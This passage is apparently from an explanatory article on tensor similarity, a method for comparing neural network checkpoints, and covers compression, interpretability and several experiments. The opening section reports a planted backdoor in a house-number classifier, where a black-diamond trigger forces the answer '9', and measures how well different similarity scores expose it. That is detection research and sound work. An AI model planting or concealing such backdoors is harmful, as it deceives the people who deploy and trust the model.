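
### The backdoor experiment

The third experiment was the house-number backdoor from the first section, in which a black diamond made the network answer "9" 96% of the time. For each measure, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues calculated a separation score. This is the average similarity between checkpoints on the same side of the attack, minus the average similarity between checkpoints on opposite sides:

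| Comparison | Separation score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Cosine between weights | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity, digit-9 slice | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the trigger | 0.62 |

The digit-9 slice has the highest score among the measures that don't require the trigger. An analyst doesn't need to know the target either, because they can calculate all ten slices and look for the one that changed most.

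The measures are on different scales, so the difference between 0.24 and 0.15 is weaker evidence than it appears. Further training on clean images would also change the tensor somewhat, but this effect seems small, because the digit-9 slice changed little in the control stage of the forgetting experiment.

Detecting a backdoor this way requires a checkpoint from before the attack, which someone who downloads only the compromised model doesn't have. Checking a reduced model is easier because the original is available. If truncation removed the backdoor, accuracy on clean images could stay the same, but the digit-9 slice should still show the change.

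### A two-layer language model

The networks in those three experiments have only one bilinear layer, so the fourth experiment is the only test of depth. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained their small attention-only language model on about 3.9 billion tokens from the Pile, a large collection of text, in five hours on one GPU. The embedding and unembedding account for 2.1 million of the model's 2.9 million parameters.

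They saved 101 checkpoints, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and compared them in five ways:

- final hidden vectors on text from the Pile
- logits on the same text
- logits on random Gaussian inputs
- weight cosine
- tensor similarity

Tensor similarity showed several blocks with sharp transitions, while the other four measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. A further score measured how much better the model predicted common short sequences from the training data than held-out text. This score changed through most of training, so the model was still learning while those four measures changed little.

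However, no one knows the correct pattern of similarity for this model, so the experiment can't show which measure is right. The researchers haven't worked out what changed in the model at each transition, and a drop in a layerwise score doesn't prove that the overall function changed.

High degree may also make the transitions look sharper. The degree-25 terms contain five copies of the first layer's output, so a first-layer similarity of 0.9 falls to about $0.9^5 = 0.59$ in these terms, even if the second layer hasn't changed.

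### Gaussian inputs and real text

Under the Gaussian metric, tensor similarity measures agreement on normally distributed inputs. To test whether it also predicts agreement on other inputs, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer networks to find the second-largest of four numbers. They used nine input distributions, with five training runs for each and 14 checkpoints per run. For eight of the nine distributions, the correlation between tensor similarity and output similarity was above 0.9.

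The exception was a distribution with three normal inputs and a fourth fixed at −10, where the correlation was 0.61. The fourth number is almost never the second-largest, so the researchers suggest that many weights have little influence on the result. The size of the constant may also be a cause, because −10 multiplies some coefficients by 10 and others by 100. A difference too small to affect tensor similarity can therefore change the outputs a lot.

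The networks also had no biases, so they couldn't distinguish $x$ from $-x$. Accuracy stayed at about 50% or lower on the six distributions that are symmetric around zero, so many of the high correlations come from networks that never learned the task.

For a language model, the exception may matter more than the eight successes. Embedded text also occupies a small part of the input space, and a Gaussian input is usually a mixture of tokens that no text could produce. In an online discussion of the paper, one reader objected that much of the measured difference between two language models would come from how they behave on random strings. A member of the team replied that they consider this an advantage, and that the metric can instead use the covariance of a chosen dataset.

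The reply is convincing for finding backdoors, which attackers design to stay inactive on ordinary data. It is less convincing for checking whether a reduced model still predicts text well. Using the data's covariance helps, but this only matches the data's variances and correlations. An input that is 1 or −1 with equal probability has the same variance as a standard normal input, but its fourth power averages 1 instead of 3. The squared output of even a single bilinear layer depends on fourth powers of its inputs, so the covariance alone doesn't determine how similar two models are on real text.

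### Failures and their signs

The table lists the main ways in which these comparisons can mislead and how to detect each one.

| Failure | Sign | Further check |
|---|---|---|
| Small tensor error, large loss | Similarity is near 1, but loss or KL divergence rises on ordinary data | Centre the logits and test how removed directions affect predictions |
| Good loss, changed behaviour off the data | Test outputs agree, but they differ on new kinds of input, or one tensor slice changes sharply | Test on inputs unlike the training data and compare the slices |
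| Low similarity between equal functions | The weight or layerwise score is low, but outputs agree on random inputs | Test equality with random inputs modulo a prime |
| Same accuracy, different answers | Average scores match, but individual predictions change | Count flips in both directions |

Checking the model before truncation as well as after can help locate an error. ODT's changes of coordinates should leave the function the same apart from rounding, so a larger difference before truncation points to a bug. After truncation, some difference is normal, and the analyst has to decide how much is acceptable.

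### From matching a function to explaining it

A reduced model can pass all of these checks and still be impossible to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore propose judging an explanation by its faithfulness and complexity. An explanation is faithful if someone could use it to reconstruct each part of the model to within a chosen tolerance. Its complexity is its length in bits. They prefer the shortest faithful explanation.

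They divide the complexity of a model $M$ into two costs. The representation cost $L^{\text{rep}}$ is the number of bits needed to describe the model's parts and the connections between them. The interpretation cost $L^{\text{int}}$ is the number of bits needed to relate those parts to human concepts. Replacing $M$ with a more compact model $M'$ helps only if

$$L^{\text{rep}}(M)-L^{\text{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\text{int}}(M')-L^{\text{int}}(M).$$

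In other words, the bits saved on the representation must at least make up for any extra cost of interpretation. Their worked example is a linear classifier that uses 64 features to identify an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 for each component or connection:

| Version | Structure | Weights | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One matrix for everything | 48 | 2,048 | 2,096 |
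| Separate animal and colour parts that share a hidden vector | 160 | 1,664 | 1,824 |
| The same, but the colour part no longer uses the hidden vector | 144 | 1,600 | 1,744 |

These numbers cover only the representation cost. Gauderis and colleagues argue that separating the two parts can't make the classifier harder to interpret, which is reasonable here. In general, the interpretation cost depends on the person, and they don't measure it. They suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people should find easier to understand, such as sparse ones. A shorter description is then certain to lower the total cost only if the code ranks structures in the same order as people do.

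Their measure of faithfulness also needs care in deep networks. They claim that reconstructing every part recovers the behaviour of the whole, but this is guaranteed only if the reconstruction is exact. Otherwise small errors can compound, as in the earlier chain of squaring layers, so an analyst who checks each part to within a tolerance still has to compare the complete models. If the analyst compares only the complete models, however, a part of the simplified model may not correspond to any part of the original.

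In practice, interpretation has been the harder problem. Riggs reports in his post on models below a billion parameters that he can't yet interpret a tensor transformer the size of GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. He has been trying to reverse-engineer one language task and some toy algorithmic tasks in tensor networks, and finds even these very difficult.

The online discussion of tensor similarity gives a more specific reason. ODT reduces the number of directions in each layer, but almost every remaining direction still connects to many in the next, so later features are hard to explain in terms of earlier ones. Rotating the coordinates could make the connections sparser, but the directions would still have to be perpendicular, which limits how sparse the connections can become.
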